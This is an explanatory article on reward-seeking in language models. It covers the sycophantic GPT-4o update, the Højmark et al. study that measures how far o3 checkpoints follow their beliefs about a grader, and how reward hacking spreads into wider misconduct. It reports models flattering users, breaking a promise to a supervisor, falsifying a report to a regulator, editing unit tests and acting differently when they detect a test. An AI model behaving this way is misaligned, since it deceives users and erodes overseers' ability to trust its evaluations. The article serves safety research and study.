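OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

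The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change makes ratings 20% of the reward, the candid answer leads by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. In a group of these two answers, the candid one's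 advantage would go from +1 to −1.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Such tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one shared a weakness with the reward. Similarly, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge missed the same faults as the training judge. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

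The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough about the model's behavior to change its system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction still measures what users like, so giving it more weight may reduce the bias without removing it.

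OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, covered the release process. The company committed to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned optional early trials for some updates. Neither explanation reports how often the faulty model flattered people, so outsiders cannot judge how much its behaviour changed.

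### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

A trait can spread even if no reward signal mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, a simple version is

change in share = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄

Here *p* is the share of answers with the trait, *r₁* and *r₀* are the average rewards of answers with and without it, and *r̄* is the average reward of all answers. This version assumes that each update multiplies an answer's probability by its reward and then rescales. If 40% of answers have a warm tone and an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the others, one update raises the share of warm answers by about 8 percentage points.

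The researchers first tested the idea on a toy policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers set its correlation with a separate trait. Although the reward function never changed, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if no action had it. Similarly, the phrases planted in the arithmetic experiments spread when they accompanied right answers.

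### A habit or a model of the grader

A model that flatters users may simply have a habit of doing so, or it may have learned what a grader is and work out what the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the second reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their study, a collaboration between the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, appeared in July 2026.

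A model can earn high reward without seeking it. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, and it needed no concept of a score to do this. By contrast, one version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked for an odd number while a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

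A model that flatters by habit keeps flattering after it learns that the grader now penalises flattery, until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeker stops as soon as it learns of the change, but may start again where it expects no grader.

A reward-seeker is hard to detect with ordinary testing because it behaves as its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior. Its written reasoning can reveal that it is seeking reward, but not reliably. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

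### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour followed. They did this in three steps:

1. A language model wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences.
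2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, about 9,200 documents per copy.
3. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when users want them

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in favour of the grader. The gap is negative if the model follows users instead, and zero if it follows neither. The researchers used log-odds when averaging over many tasks, so that rates near 0% or 100% did not hide an effect.

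The two authorities must have conflicting preferences because, in pilot tests with only one authority, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model could then follow the grader's preference in order to please users. The documents also never describe AI models acting on the preferences, since the copies might imitate those models. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and chose the other side.

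The researchers used two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership and with invented EU laws on coding style, as well as with users' preferences. The laws served as a control because there is little reason to expect them to influence a model.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users followed the grader slightly more than it followed users. The researchers think this is because the original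 model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users was weak. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the gap in a single version.

### Successive checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of authorities, style choice and direction, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

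Averaged over these tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour from the earliest to the latest checkpoint, with an estimated probability of almost 100% in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, however, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

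A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had a programming task it could not finish without a certain tool, but it could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

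| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the first set did not make it more dishonest. The second set made it keep its promise, apparently because it expected a reward for doing so. A similar pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify a report to a regulator.

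The gap might instead have grown because later checkpoints recall the documents better. On ten of the task sets, the share of the answers with the longest reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap against each authority still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of those ten sets, so the check relies on few examples.

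Longer reasoning did not explain the increase either. A remaining possibility is that a model with more programming training pays more attention to anything closely related to code, and a grader is closer to code than users or company leaders are. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so.

### Released models and a failed replication

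OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, and the experiments do not show how the public version of o3 behaves. The experiments cover one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Safety training may reduce reward-seeking, or it may only teach a model which behaviour safety graders reward, and ordinary tests could not distinguish the two outcomes. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for the second possibility from earlier work, in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

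The result also may not apply to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they needed many attempts to make their own method reliable.

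Some released models now cheat rarely. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated in over 10%. These tests don't show why a model avoids cheating, and a reward-seeker that recognised a test for cheating would have good reason to be honest.

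Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how they are being tested or supervised, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though the test rates were inaccurate.

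### Why varied training may favour the pursuit of reward

Developers usually try to remove a bad habit by training the model on more varied tasks, because a trick that works on one kind of task fails on others. Varied tasks don't remove reward-seeking in the same way, because it works on any task where the model can guess what the grader will reward.

Training in varied environments may even encourage it, because a strategy that works in many environments can improve with practice in any of them, while a trick specific to one improves only with practice there.

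A simplified example shows how this could matter when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose a policy gets 10,000 attempts in total, spread evenly over its environments. It needs 100 attempts in an environment to learn a trick specific to it, and 2,000 attempts across all environments to learn the general strategy of working out what a grader checks. With ten environments, the policy gets 1,000 attempts in each and learns all ten tricks within its first 1,000 attempts overall, well before it could learn the general strategy. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts in each, so it learns none of the tricks, but it still learns the general strategy after 2,000 attempts.

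The example assumes that practice in one environment helps fully in all the others, and it applies equally to desirable general skills, such as reading instructions carefully. So whether reward-seeking gains from a variety of environments depends on how well it transfers between them and how much more reward it earns than simply doing the task. Researchers have so far discussed such questions mostly qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

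### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

Learning a single way to cheat can also make a model more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests instead of solving the problems. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase.

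In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments in which a model learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the hacks. According to Højmark and colleagues, the misbehavior spreads because each rewarded hack pushes the model away from doing what its developers intend, and the model may learn to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal.

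Changing the training prompt reduced the spread. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may use the exploit, or even ask it to. A model that edits the unit tests still earns the same reward, but it is now following instructions, so it no longer learns to act against its developers' wishes. The developers leave the permission out of the prompt when they deploy the model.

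Inoculation prompting does not repair the grader, and the model still learns the exploit. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy, citing Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that such measures can hide misconduct until something in the prompt triggers it. The model would then look safe in a test without that trigger.
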